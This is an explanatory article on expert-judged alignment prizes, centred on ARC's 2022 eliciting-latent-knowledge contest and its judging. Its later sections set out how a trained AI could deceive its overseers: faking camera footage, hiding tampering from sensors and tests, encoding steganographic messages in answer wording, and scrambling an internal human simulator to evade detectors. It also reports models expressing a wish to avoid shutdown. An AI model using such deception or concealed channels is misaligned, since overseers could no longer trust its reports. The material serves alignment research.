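# Expert-judged prizes for conceptual alignment problems

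## What an expert-judged prize is and why alignment theory needs judges

In an expert-judged prize, chosen judges decide who wins based on their opinions, with no measurement or proof to settle the question. Sponsors in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have offered such prizes since 2017, mostly for written proposals and arguments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, ran the best documented one in early 2022. It concerned eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, even when people could not catch a false answer. ARC received 197 proposals, used its own judgment to decide which ones had earned money, and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

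Other sponsors rely on an objective test, a check that gives the same verdict whoever runs it, such as a benchmark score or a computer-checked proof. ARC itself turned to one in 2026. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* it asked for algorithms that take the weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and estimate the network's average output. AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, compares each estimate with a reference value, which it gets by running the network on a large pool of random inputs. On each network an entry scores

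error × max(0.5, C/B),

where the error is the mean squared difference from the reference, C is the computation the algorithm used and B is its budget. The lowest average wins. An algorithm that gets by on half its budget has its error halved, and further savings bring nothing more. Nobody has to find the algorithm convincing.

Tests of this kind can also score more entries than any panel could read. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a contest run by an unrelated organization with a confusingly similar name, reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams on the contest's scored track. A separate track for papers drew 90 submissions. The organizers added five runners-up to that track because of the papers' quality, which a leaderboard could not have measured.

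### Paying for effort and paying for results

Grants and salaries pay for effort in advance, so the sponsor looks at a person's record and plans, and takes the loss if the work produces nothing. A prize pays for results after the sponsor has looked at the finished work, so the people who worked and did not win take the loss.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has awarded both grants and a prize to the Forecasting Research Institute. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports $6.3 million in grants over three years for the institute's future research, and a separate $75,000 prize for a forecasting tournament it had already held without Open Philanthropy's money. A grant can also pay for a prize contest, as when Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to AI Alignment Awards, a small group that used it to run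 one in 2022 and 2023.

Expert opinion matters for both grants and prizes, since somebody has to choose the grantees too. Any research may fail, but entrants in an expert-judged prize, unlike grantees, also run the risk that their work succeeds and the judges don't recognize it.

Prizes also differ in how many entries they pay. A threshold prize goes to every entry that meets a stated standard. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, for example, ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal it thought met its standard, and up to $50,000 for proposals it found especially promising. A rank-order contest pays the best few entries, however good or bad the entries are overall. Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest paid two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000.

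Judges can assess each entry alone under a threshold, but to rank entries they must compare them, which is awkward when one essay offers a theorem and the next a research plan. The sponsor of a rank-order contest also knows the total payout beforehand, while the payout for a threshold prize depends on how many people meet the threshold. ARC ended up paying 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions.

The AI Worldviews Contest also shows how much a prize can depend on its judges. Entries addressed when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. According to the summary on the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, the main criterion was how well an entry brought out considerations that changed a judge's beliefs. Only the judges could assess that, and Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel might reasonably have picked different winners.

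### Conceptual problems

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Its conceptual problems are the ones researchers work on mainly through argument, definition and thought experiment. One example is the shutdown problem, which is to design a system that shuts down when people press a button, does nothing to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. A system that competently pursues a goal may have reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

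The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields they can see whether a number went up, as with a benchmark. In what he calls normal science, they can check claims using experiments or mathematics. Conceptual research has no such checks, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing about it.

Carlsmith's category depends on which checks are available, not on how abstract the thinking is. He includes ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge but leaves out relativity, which was clearly a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

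Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of evaluating this sort of work, citing stubborn disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics. But he concedes that analytic philosophers often agree about which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, and a prize panel mostly needs that kind of agreement. Whether alignment researchers agree even about quality is an empirical question, and Carlsmith says they disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

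### The argument for judges

The argument for judges starts from the fact that superhuman AI does not exist yet. Researchers cannot test a proposed off-switch on one, and the experiment might be a bad idea even if they could. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the problem as a missing signal. Researchers want to know whether a deployed model will act against its developers' intentions, but they can measure only stand-ins, such as results from honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and trials on weaker models. They then have to judge how much those results reveal about what the deployed model will do.

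This premise won't hold indefinitely. Carlsmith notes that several topics that began as pure theory, including deceptive AI, have since become open to experiment. One of the winning entries in the AI Alignment Awards shutdown contest was an experimental paper. Ethan Perez and three co-authors had language models write 154 sets of test questions and found, among many other results, that more training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Nobody yet knows how this finding bears on a far more capable system that controls its own off switch, and the judges had to guess before they could decide how much the paper was worth to the contest.

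The goal of alignment theory has no agreed formal statement. If it had one, a proof could settle who had won, and the lack of experiments would matter less. When AI Alignment Awards announced its contests, Sam Bowman, a researcher helping with a rival prize that had partly measurable criteria, complained about the contests' subjective criteria. The organizers answered that they too would prefer precise criteria, all else equal, but that the core problems had "not been sufficiently well-operationalized" to allow them. Their call for entries supports this, since one way to win money was to define the shutdown problem more rigorously.

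Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on the subject, disagreed in the comments. He considered the technical side of the problem "mostly solved" and listed papers with mathematical proofs. One reader replied that a paper of Holtman's solved a toy version and did not address real systems. Another doubted that the listed methods would work for an AI able to do impressive new things, which was the case he cared about. He admitted that he did not yet have a clear definition of the problem. Holtman granted that until a real artificial general intelligence exists, people can only speculate about how hard it will be to make one accept correction. He was right that the proofs exist, but the three of them could not agree on what a proof would have to establish, which is the premise he was disputing.

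Finally, an idea can be valid but irrelevant to the problem, even if it is an exact theorem with a correct proof. Maximilian Snyder's entry in the shutdown contest came close to that level of rigor. According to AI Alignment Awards' report of the results, he proved that no agent can satisfy two attractive-looking conditions on its preferences without having circular preferences. The proof needs only a small decision problem with four possible actions, and a proof-checking program could verify it.

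The program would confirm that the two conditions conflict. It would not show whether a designer should want either of them, whether a trained neural network has preferences orderly enough for the theorem to apply, or whether knowing about the conflict helps anyone build a machine that can be turned off. A sponsor is paying to find out these things, so someone who knows the problem well needs to judge them.

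Experts do not need to judge every part of an entry. If an entry contains a proof, a sponsor can have a machine check whether the proof is valid and ask people only whether it is relevant.

### Can a better question replace the judges?

One reply is that sponsors should first find a precise question whose answer would matter, then pay whoever answers it. ARC tried this in 2023. In *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, it offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two questions about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. An entrant could settle a question and win by proving that an algorithm works or by proving a lower bound, meaning that no sufficiently fast algorithm exists.

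No one submitted a full solution. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* records three consolation awards of $500 for contributions that ARC considered useful, so once no entry passed the test, the awards depended on opinion. The same post explains that ARC no longer expected its methods to have the mathematical property that the two problems were meant to secure. In January 2024, after the contest had closed, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) solved a weaker version than the one ARC had originally wanted. A proof checker could certify every line of such work, but it could not detect that the sponsor's priorities had changed.

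Something similar happened with the 2026 estimation challenge, where the test is a measured score. ARC wants methods that work out a network's behaviour from its weights, and is much less interested in methods that run the network on samples. In the first phase, the best scores tended to come from variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organizers changed the networks from 256 units wide and 32 layers deep to 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make a non-sampling approach more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. ARC also kept a judged prize beside the scored ones, worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. Under the *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC will award it at its discretion to the method that most improves understanding.

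None of this counts against objective tests, which are easier to run and harder to dispute. ARC was pleased that it could finally pursue some of its core problems by improving a well-defined number. But arriving at that number took years of conceptual work, and when it rewarded the wrong thing, people had to use their judgment about the research to notice and change it.

### The contrast with mathematics

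Mathematics in 2026 is an example of a field with agreed problem statements. OpenAI reported that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Jacobs, in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, writes that the effort took up to 10,000 agents and 88 hours, with a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had written the question down long before, and once the proof passes the checker, it doesn't matter whether anyone finds it persuasive.

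Even so, mathematicians want to understand a proof, not just verify it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes an AI proof that continues from where his own work stopped. He supposed he might check the calculations in an afternoon but still not know why the approach made sense. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist quoted in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, calls human understanding the goal of mathematical research.

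Without that understanding, a mathematician still has a true theorem, but an alignment researcher can't tell whether the theorem applies to any machine. If AI makes correct proofs easy to produce, as it seems to be doing, more of the work in alignment theory will be deciding which proofs matter.

### Reasons to distrust the judges

A field can need judges and still lack reliable ones. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. More worrying are the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research includes many of these.

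Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905. The delay did little harm in physics, but alignment researchers may discover a mistake only by observing a dangerous system already in use.

Entrants write about AI agents that developers train to win human approval. The errors that survive this training will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Entrants who know the panel's views probably face a milder form of the same pressure to win approval.

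In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader objected that Carlsmith was missing how much ordinary science also depends on conceptual progress. The point is fair, and it suggests that relying on expert opinion is more normal than Carlsmith's three-way division implies. Biology still differs from alignment, though, because a biologist with a muddled concept will sooner or later get an experimental result that does not fit it.

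### The main contests

Four contests supply most of the evidence on how expert-judged prizes work in practice. LessWrong, the forum that hosted the AI Alignment Prize, lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries over its four rounds. The prize amounts come from the organizers' announcements of the first round, *AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018), and the last, *Announcement* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev). The money for the contests came from a small group. Paul Christiano, who funded the AI Alignment Prize, later founded ARC, which held its own contest, and Open Philanthropy paid for the two contests after that.

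| Contest | Years | Sponsor | Money paid | Entries | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 2017–2018 | Paul Christiano | $15,000 in the first round, $20,000 in the fourth | 99 over four rounds | Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, with Christiano as a third organizer in the first round |
| ELK prize | 2022 | ARC | $274,000 | 197 | ARC |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–2023 | Open Philanthropy | $61,000 in final prizes, plus honorable mentions of $1,000 each | 118 | Four first-round judges, then Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth |
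| AI Worldviews Contest | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $225,000 | 135 | A panel for Open Philanthropy |

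## Writing the rule for winning: the 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge

When ARC opened its contest in January 2022, it had no solution to eliciting latent knowledge and no test for recognizing one. Its long report on the problem went through a series of attempted solutions and described how each could fail, and ARC based its rule for winning on those failures.

### The diamond in the vault

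*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem in a building that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so its owners train an AI to do it. The AI's core is a model called the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose forecast is rated best.

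The weakness is that people rate the video rather than what happens in the room. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Training rewarded the AI for footage that people like, and helping the thief is one way to get that footage, so the thief succeeds without outwitting the AI.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might defeat them too, and because owners who keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it are already in a bad position.

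However, the predictor can forecast the faked footage correctly only if it has taken the fakery into account, so its internal state contains information about the theft. To extract that information, the owners attach a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

Training the reporter requires examples with correct answers, and people can supply those only for situations they understand. The hope is that a reporter trained on easy cases will still answer honestly in hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's latent knowledge, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the same video would believe and gives that as its answer.

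| Is the diamond in the room? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind perfect fake footage | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training can distinguish between reporters only by their answers, which are the same in the first two rows. Adding the third row to the training data would favor the human simulator, because people would mistakenly label it "yes" and the simulator would give the same answer.

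### Bayes nets as a test case

To argue about which reporter would come out of training, ARC had to assume something about how the predictor works inside. It supposed that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked probabilities. Each node stands for a fact, such as the voltage on a wire or the whereabouts of the diamond, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the probabilities of its nodes, each taken given the nodes that point to it (its parents):

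P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Inference means fixing the known nodes and calculating probabilities for the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, then works out everything else, including the rest of the video. People see the whole video and the actions, and use their own, different net to infer the remaining facts.

Let z be what the predictor has worked out about its nodes, and h the values of the nodes in the human net. The direct translator computes h = f(z), where f translates the predictor's nodes into the human ones. Suppose the predictor has a node for what occupies each point in space, while people have one node for where the diamond is. Then f searches the points for the diamond and checks whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from z and computes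 P(h | video, actions) in the human net.

Christiano and colleagues argued that a training method should at least work if the predictor is one large Bayes net. They did not believe that a real neural network is this simple, but they saw no reason why messier reasoning would make an honest reporter easier to get.

### Propose and break

ARC's method is a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter should emerge in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The builder may answer that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If that answer holds up, the breaker has to describe another world. Otherwise, the builder has to propose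 another strategy.

The breaker has to show a case where the model understands the question and has the knowledge to answer it correctly, but still gives a clearly wrong answer. A case where it's debatable whether an event counts as tampering isn't enough.

The builder is constrained too, because the strategy must use only a little more computation than training the AI without it would. One reader suggested rewarding the predictor itself for making its predictions using concepts that people recognize. The reply was that such a predictor might forecast less well, and developers who skipped the precaution would then outcompete those who took it.

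Several rounds in the report try to improve the training data. First the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the results truthfully. The breaker replies with a reporter that catches every trick a person could have thought of but no others. Next the builder gives the operator AI assistants that do science and extend what people know. The breaker supposes that ordinary training discovers some facts with far less compute than science would take, so assistants that matched the predictor's knowledge would need much more compute than the predictor. Finally the builder searches directly for the changes to the human net that would most improve its forecasts. The breaker supposes that the best net has no node for "diamond", so nobody can use it to label anything.

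Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough, so they turned to penalties based on how the reporter computes its answers. Most of the obstacles contest entrants faced came from that part of the work.

### The nine listed features

The Alignment Research Center's contest rules listed nine features of worlds in which existing proposals failed. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or argue that some were impossible or could not occur together. Features 1 to 3 make honesty difficult, 4 to 6 make cheating easy, and 7 to 9 hide tampering.

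The first three concern size. The dictionary between the two nets may be arbitrarily complex (1), the human net may be simpler than the predictor's by any margin (2), and each human concept may depend on a fixed share of a predictor that can be as large as the breaker likes, so that translating takes any amount of computation (3). Together they defeat the idea of penalizing complicated reporters. The penalty is meant to favor the translator, which needs only a dictionary, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human thinking. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor thinks in atoms or fields, counting the people in a room from its internal state could take a longer program than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues conceded that this example was unrealistic but thought other mismatches between concepts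 could have the same effect.

Feature 4 defeats a penalty on slow reporters. The simulator has to reason about a video as a person would, which takes a lot of computation, whereas the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. The breaker supposes that the simulator can reason well enough to match the translator on every training question. Some problems, such as reading an encrypted message, are too hard for the simulator, but the translator might fail on them too. ARC was least sure of this feature, and its rules left open the possibility that an entrant could generate hard questions that only an honest reporter could answer with little computation.

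Under feature 5, a model can sometimes tell what a person will believe before it can tell what is true. This defeats a penalty on reporters that read the late stages of the predictor's computation. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond. A simulator usually has to wait to learn whether people will see a clue, such as the robber's fake screen ripping on camera. But a careful robber might rig the camera first and steal only if nobody will ever find out. People will then believe the diamond is safe whether or not he steals it, so a simulator can answer before the predictor has worked out whether he does.

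Feature 6 is that the predictor may be huge but have a short description, like a simulation run on simple physical laws. Christiano and colleagues had considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to playing a Klingon recording for a Chinese translator suspected of fraud. An honest translator would be lost, but a fraud would carry on as before. But a cheating reporter can avoid the penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. A short description makes this easier because there is less to memorize.

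The last three features come from a separate post, the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which answers suggestions from outside researchers. Some tampering looks innocent to people throughout (7). Once it is done, there may be no further action that would reveal it (8). It may also have nothing recognizably in common with tampering that people can see (9).

Outsiders had proposed withholding some sensors from the predictor, so that people would have evidence it was not trained to predict. ARC answered that a reporter could guess where the extra sensors were and simulate a person who sees those as well. Others had proposed running new experiments afterwards. In response, ARC imagined an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room and fake the result of any test, for example by producing the sound and the yolk when someone breaks an egg.

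A subtler idea was to call a situation suspicious if a short series of actions would reveal something odd. ARC supposed that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Exposing 200 steps of tampering would then take only 10 steps, which is encouraging. But an AI can also produce odd-looking evidence in an untouched room by tampering from scratch. If that takes 200 steps, any room the AI has tampered with for more than 2,100 steps will look less suspicious than an untouched one. ARC's own example used 1,100 steps, which is too few on these figures, but the argument still holds.

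The example behind feature 9 is an AI that first installs a device on itself that cuts its power unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. People who looked for a slightly different sequence of actions that tampered openly would find none, because any change shuts the AI down before it tampers with anything.

### What the rules promised

Entrants could win a prize without solving the problem. To meet the $5,000 standard in the rules of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a proposal had to handle every listed counterexample, so that a breaker would have to specify something new about the world to defeat it. ARC offered the top prize of $50,000 for a proposal that was promising and new to ARC, or that took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, new counterexamples, and entries that clarified the problem or were interesting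 in some other way.

So a proposal could win $5,000 or $50,000 depending on whether breaking it took a new counterexample or a new idea, and only the person who broke it could tell which.

ARC was willing to pay for ideas it had already had. It explained that a major purpose of the contest was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to start contributing. Someone who independently reached an idea that ARC had once taken seriously had shown that they understood the problem.

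People who sent several proposals were guaranteed at least what their best one would have earned, but might not get much more, so they had little reason to split one idea into several. Entrants could also email an outline and, if ARC had time, get back a short verdict ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify." This was valuable because, before spending weeks on an idea, they could find out whether ARC was likely to reject it.

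ARC said that the rules were not fully precise and that it would make awards at its discretion. It also told entrants that it doubted better data alone could solve the problem, and that it would set a higher standard for proposals that only penalized a reporter's behavior than for those that involved looking inside the model. Entrants were better off knowing this, although it probably steered them toward what ARC already believed.

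### A bar that could rise

ARC expanded its list of counterexamples after awarding retroactive prizes for proposals that predated the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It added the counterexamples that defeated those proposals, and every later entry had to survive them.

The same could happen during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC reserved the right to describe the idea in a public comment, credit its authors and post a counterexample. All later submissions would then have to address that counterexample. An entrant who had spent January on the idea could suddenly become ineligible through no fault in the work.

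The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries that arrived before January 14 first. It announced the winners in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, but delayed publishing summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples until after the final deadline of February 15. The delay protected late entrants from a sudden rise in the standard, but some of them must have been unknowingly working on ideas that ARC already had counterexamples to.

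A sponsor has to choose between these two problems. If it publishes each counterexample at once, it avoids paying repeatedly for the same idea and later entrants can build on earlier ones, but some people lose work they have nearly finished. If it waits, everyone is judged by the same standard, but the sponsor pays for duplicates. ARC later said it had underestimated how many entrants would arrive at the same ideas, so the choice mattered more than it had expected. Publishing the counterexamples on a date announced in advance, with a second round to follow, would have avoided most of the unfairness.

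When a proposal builds on someone else's idea, it can also be unclear who deserves the money. In the forum discussion of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one retroactive winner estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize, based on the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, because it produces no proposal without the winner. If it comes second, it raises the chance of the idea from 0.5 to 1. The average of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25. The winner believed that ARC had made the transfer, but the rules didn't provide for one, so Viteri's share depended on the winner offering it.

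### What the rule left to the judges

Most expert-judged prizes ask a panel whether an entry is good, but ARC mainly asked itself whether it could break the entry with the counterexamples already on its list. That is a better question for a contest because a judge who answers it has to describe a particular world and a particular dishonest reporter, and other people can check that description for mistakes. Entrants can also test their own proposals against the listed counterexamples before submitting.

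The rule works only if people agree about what counts as failure. ARC had no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. Christiano and colleagues were content to proceed without one because every proposal so far had failed in a way nobody would dispute. They expected the field to have made significant progress by the time someone produced a proposal whose failures were debatable. They compared their informal arguments to a mathematician's informal proof, which the mathematician could make precise on request.

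The larger difficulty is that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was both breaker and judge. It wrote the counterexamples and decided whether a new one was really different from an old one and how much the difference was worth. ARC later acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls. In the report's game, the builder gets to answer the breaker. Contest entrants could submit another proposal, and ARC might ask questions about the first, but the rules did not entitle entrants to reply before the verdict.

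The burden of proof also favored the breaker. ARC claimed only that the failures it described were possible, and the builder had to show that they were not. In the online discussion, one reader proposed training the reporter against a series of evaluators, each harder to fool than the last, with heavy penalties for lying. The breaker answered that the reporter might learn to imitate the best evaluator in the series. The reader objected that the reporter would never have seen that evaluator. The breaker replied that in the worst case the reporter happens to be able to imitate it anyway, and that the builder must show that training would not find such a reporter. It is hard to see how an entrant could have shown this without a theory of what training finds, which nobody had.

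ARC did not use this advantage as fully as it could have. One reader raised a family of counterexamples in which the model breaks out of the restrictions placed on it. ARC replied that it was not asking entrants to handle these, and would definitely pay $50,000 for a proposal with no other weakness. This was generous and sensible for the research, but it also meant that ARC's taste decided which possible worlds counted. ARC conceded in the same reply that the choice of what to tackle first was partly aesthetic.

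### The dispute over the worst case

Under the worst-case standard, any conceivable failure, however unlikely, rules out a proposal. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* warns that many of ARC's objections will seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre.

One entrant objected afterwards that this was a strange way to evaluate safety proposals. If the aim is to make a catastrophe less likely, it seems more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk. A method that would work in most realistic cases is worth having, but it gets the same verdict in ARC's game as one that would almost never work. The entrant also asked what would make ARC change course, and whether it would keep looking for a worst-case solution if it still had none and came to believe that human-level AI was two years away.

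ARC's main reply is that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, as systems become able to outsmart people. Christiano and colleagues feared that this failure might come with little warning and leave no time to find another method. A method that works whatever the model has learned would not carry that risk.

They also thought that the worst case might be easier to study, because researchers can try many strategies on paper, using very simple imaginary worlds, in the time it takes to build and test one. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. If no such solution existed, they expected the search to show developers where existing methods would break and to produce partial remedies. They also considered likelier cases, in an appendix to their report on practical approaches. The Alignment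 Research Center agreed that estimating which failures were most probable would be interesting, but said that its counterexamples had a different purpose.

The objection is right about deployment. A developer who has to release a system next month should want the method most likely to work, and a list of conceivable failures without probabilities is a poor guide to choosing it. The timing argument supports having some people, but not necessarily everyone, work on the worst case.

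Neither side emphasized it, but ARC's standard has an advantage for a prize, because judges are more likely to agree on whether a described world would defeat a proposal than on the proposal's chance of working. To estimate that chance, they would need probabilities for how future AI systems will think, and they have no track record to draw on. Two careful judges could put the same proposal at 5% and 50%, with no way to settle the matter before the money was due. The drawback is that the sponsor has no assurance that the winning proposals are the ones most likely to help.

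## Judging the entries to the 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had 197 proposals to judge. Under its rule, it had to decide whether breaking each proposal required a counterexample not already on its list. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, totaling $250,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The announcement had offered nothing below $5,000, so the honorable mentions were an addition for good entries that did not meet the standard.

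Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 25 people had put the chance of an award at 31% in the question *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022). The site resolved the question as "No" on March 9, about three weeks after the deadline. The Alignment Research Center's announcement did not offer the $100,000 prize that some secondary accounts mention.

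Mark Xu, who co-wrote the original report, said in the forum discussion of the Alignment Research Center's results that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick for solving the problem. He still put the chance of a complete solution at perhaps one in three.

### The first round

The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded $70,000 for them. Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest prize of the contest. Four other awards were for $10,000 and two were for $5,000. ARC counted eight winners, but its list has only seven different names because Jacob Hilton appears twice, once alone and once with Holly Mandel.

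Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board, so ARC declared him ineligible. The announcement had no rule about board members. ARC still judged his proposals, published the amount they would have earned, and named him alongside the winners in the final results, so readers could see that a board member had entered and how the judges had rated him.

Entrants shared an online document with ARC and allowed it to comment, in case the judges had questions. In *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, Viteri describes his second entry as mostly a copy of his first, with changes that Xu had requested by email. He won $10,000 in the first round. Asking for revisions helps judges avoid rejecting a good idea because it was badly explained. However, a judge who does so may contribute to the final entry, and entrants whose drafts prompt no questions miss the chance to improve them.

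### How ARC broke the main proposals

After the deadline, ARC grouped the entries into families and published a counterexample for each. The main families covered about 90% of the submissions.

| Proposal | How ARC broke it | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | The reporter varies its answers at random | Mention for the best |
| Penalize reporters that help predict what people believe | Training produces a scrambled human simulator | Mention |
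| Reward answers that help a second AI | The reporter hides messages in its wording | Mention |
| The same, with limits on wording and checks for consistency | The reporter hides messages in the world it describes | Prize |
| Penalize answers that jump when the world barely changes | The predictor's internal description also jumps | Prize |
| Limit what the reporter sees of the predictor | Predicting people's beliefs can take less information than finding the truth | Ambiguous, but most entries had other features that helped |
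| Compress the predictor's state | A human simulator does the compressing | Prize |
| Test the reporter by changing the predictor's state | The reporter treats the change as a coded instruction | Prize |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger predictors | A predictor starts thinking in a new way | Prize |

A theft hidden by faked footage changes the direct translator's answers but not the human simulator's. It therefore seems sensible to reward reporters for varied answers, meaning answers that are hard to predict or that respond to changes in the predictor's state.

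But a dishonest reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider compatible with the video, and then answer as if that world were real. Its answers vary as much as training could require, without depending on where the diamond is. ARC considered this counterexample already on its list, so it gave the best entries in the family only a mention.

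### Scrambled simulators

Other entrants tried to detect the human simulator from its internal activity. A reporter that imitates people should contain information about how people think, and another model might be able to extract it. One entry that received an honorable mention proposed training a detector to predict a human simulator's internal activity from the reporter's. Training would then penalize the reporter whenever the detector succeeded.

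ARC replied that the reporter could contain a human simulator in scrambled form. The scrambled simulator would give the same answers, but another model could not easily reuse its internal workings. As an extreme case, ARC cited indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting a program so that it still works but reveals almost nothing about how.

An entrant objected in the comments that this method requires an absurd amount of computing resources. He quoted a 2017 experiment on a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all on. The scrambled version took 23.5 minutes to produce and filled 11.6 gigabytes. For a different construction, he quoted an estimate of 10²⁷ years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. At those rates, a scrambled simulator would surely require more computing resources than an honest reporter.

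A judge answered with an argument about scale. Suppose that simulating a person takes s units of computation and scrambling multiplies this by k, which depends on the level of security but not on the size of the program. The scrambled simulator then takes ks units. Under the contest's list, the breaker could make t, the computation needed for honest translation, as large as they liked, so they could always choose t greater than ks. Even if k were a trillion, cheating would take less computation than honest translation for a large enough predictor. The judge added that simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the actual proposals.

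The entrant accepted that the counterexample met the contest's standard, but still thought the detector would succeed in practice, since training shapes a network's internal activity so that the rest of the network can use it. The judge agreed that training could probably learn to use even a scrambled reporter. But he didn't think this was enough to save the proposals, which needed the scrambled reporter to be easier to connect to the plain one than the human simulator is to the direct translator. The contest's standard therefore allowed them to agree on the verdict even though they disagreed about real neural networks.

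### A mention or a prize: helping a second AI

The most popular of the successful ideas was to give the reporter's answers to a second AI with a task to perform, and to reward the reporter when that AI did well. This idea accounts for 16 of the 29 listings under the families in the Alignment Research Center's results. Entrants reasoned that honest answers contain useful information, since anyone who knows that the diamond is in a robber's bag can work out a good deal about what happens next.

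The second AI's task was usually to guess the predictor's internal activations. In other versions, it had to forecast future observations, or tamper with sensors or defend them. ARC thought the idea most plausible if the second AI had limited computing power. A reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers reveals information about that state, but recovering the information may take an enormous calculation.

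ARC first tried to break these proposals with steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. "The diamond is in the room" and "The room contains the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the choice between them can carry one bit of information. Twenty such choices can distinguish about a million messages. The reporter can give people answers that match what they already believe and use the phrasing of those answers to pass the second AI whatever information it needs.

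It can also use questions to which people don't know the answer. Nobody can mark those answers wrong, so the reporter is free to say "yes" or "no" according to a code. This may even be more informative than telling the truth. If the true answer is "yes" 99% of the time, an honest answer carries on average

−0.99 log₂(0.99) − 0.01 log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits.

A code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often carries a full bit of information per answer. If the reporter is rewarded for helping the second AI, training will favor the code.

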